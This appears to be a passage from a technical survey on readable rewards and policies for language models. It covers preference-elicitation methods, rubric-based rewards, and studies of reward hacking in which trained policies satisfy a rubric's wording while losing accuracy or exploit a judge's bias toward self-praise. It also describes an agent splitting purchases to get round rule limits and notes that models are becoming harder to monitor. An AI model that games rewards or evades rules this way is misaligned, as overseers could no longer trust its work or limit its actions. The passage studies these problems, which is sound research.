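1. GPT-4 proposes ten named features for the task, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
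2. The system draws many possible sets of preference weights, with more variety for the features ranked higher.
3. It finds the comparison with the highest expected information gain. Each option has two of the ten features, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question with example articles.
5. The user's answer makes the sets of weights that predicted it more probable, and the system returns to step 3.

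About 40 people took part in each condition, and each then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The learned weights predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. OPEN's comparisons also worked better than ones GPT-4 wrote. Results were significantly worse when people saw the bare feature lists instead of ordinary questions, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Current models may be much better than GPT-4 at both asking and predicting, so the comparison is worth repeating.

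Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features themselves, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. One reason is that a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. Someone who ranks science above cooking and cooking above sport might have weights of 3, 2 and 1.5, and would prefer an article on cooking and sport to one on science. With weights of 3, 1 and 0.5, the ranking is the same, but they would prefer the science article.

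OPEN's ten features are fixed, so it has the same weakness as PASTEL if a needed feature is missing. It also relies on comparisons, so it can't use the open-ended questions that did so well in GATE. *GUIDE* (2026) addresses both limits. It uses free-text remarks to update the same estimate as its structured questions, records conditional rules that weights can't express, and can add a new preference dimension if that dimension can be connected to features in the data. *VISTA* (2026) stops asking questions once the expected information from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of what was expected from the first, which could help with users who give up early.

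A developer can also train a model to ask better questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model this way, and after two rounds its responses were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. However, a language model played the users in that training.

### Written rubrics as rewards

The most direct way to give a language model a readable reward is to write down what a good response contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each training prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer, and another model, the judge, checked responses against them. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

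A rubric for a question about a minor burn might look like this:

| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions covering it loosely | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending ice | Pitfall | 0.8 |

A response that meets every criterion except the second gets (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 2.8 = 0.75.

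Gunjal and colleagues compared this explicit sum with an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each reward. The table shows the model's percentage scores on medical conversations (HealthBench) and difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). Where GPT-4o and o3-mini each wrote a set of rubrics, the scores are for GPT-4o's set.

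| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| One general rubric for all prompts | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Rubric for each prompt, explicit sum | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Rubric for each prompt, implicit score | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Judge compares with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |

The final version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) reports relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA over scoring without a rubric. Rubrics clearly helped on HealthBench, but most of the GPQA differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

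The implicit score did better than the explicit sum, but it is less readable because nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria. The general rubric, which a person could easily check in full, did no better on HealthBench than using no rubric. Separate rubrics for 20,000 prompts contain at least 140,000 criteria, so a person can check any single case but can't understand the whole set, as with a large decision tree.

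### Does a readable reward constrain the policy?

A reader of the burn rubric knows exactly what earns reward, but a response that met all four criteria and then added three paragraphs of false or irrelevant advice would still score 1.0. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy a rubric's wording but not its intended meaning.

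Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit for a criterion that required two things when the response met only one.

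Training with a stronger judge didn't make up for the gaps in the rubric. The three stronger models compared responses from before and after this training. They favored the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but favored the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

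These losses fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of what happens to attributes that a reward leaves out. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, while criteria that check for errors or penalize unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, but met a slightly smaller share of the other kind. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Their quality judges were also language models, and they ran each training set-up only once.

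The judge is another opaque component, much like the predictor in a concept bottleneck. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added biases that no rubric mentioned, such as a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise in a response. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups. After training on medical prompts with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training. The policy found a bias sooner if the favored behavior already tended to occur in good responses.

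A readable reward therefore doesn't ensure that an opaque policy does what the reward's author intended, but it does make the fault easier to diagnose. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 12,956 criteria by type and see what was underweighted, which nobody could do with an opaque reward model. Adding criteria for errors and padding is the obvious repair, but Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested it, and removing the pitfall criteria did no harm in one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. It also describes another remedy, which is to drop a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice.

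### A large model that writes a small policy

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This leaves less information for people who oversee a model by reading its reasoning, which strengthens the case for policies in which the text people read is the rule that chooses the action.

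A large model can't itself be an interpretable policy over named features, but it can write one, as in MLES and *Code Evolution for Control*. For Lunar Lander, Hu and colleagues allowed 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini and 10,000 simulated episodes. The finished program flies the lander without a language model, so the large model's hidden reasoning affects the flight only through the code, which people can read and test before they use it.

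The approach is realistic when a simulator can safely run thousands of attempts, a score captures what the user wants, simple code can handle the inputs, and good behavior fits into a few pages of code. Balancing, landing and steering in simulation meet these conditions, and heating control or a fixed procedure for approving loans might too. Answering medical questions doesn't, since a program would have to understand any question a patient might ask.

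A readable policy could handle part of some tasks. For customer emails, a language model might answer three named questions, such as whether the customer wants a refund and whether the order has arrived, and a small tree could then choose between a refund, a reply and a referral to staff. The choice would be readable, but it would depend on the language model's answers, and an opaque policy would still write any reply. A short list of rules could also block an agent's purchases above a certain amount, but the rules would limit only the actions they name. The agent might get the same result another way, such as by splitting one purchase into several.

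Better models won't necessarily write more readable policies. A search that rewards only performance doesn't penalize long programs, and a stronger model can manage longer ones. The 59-line lander program is readable, but a 5,000-line program would be as hard to follow as VIPER's largest trees. A designer who wants a readable program has to limit its length or include readability in the score.
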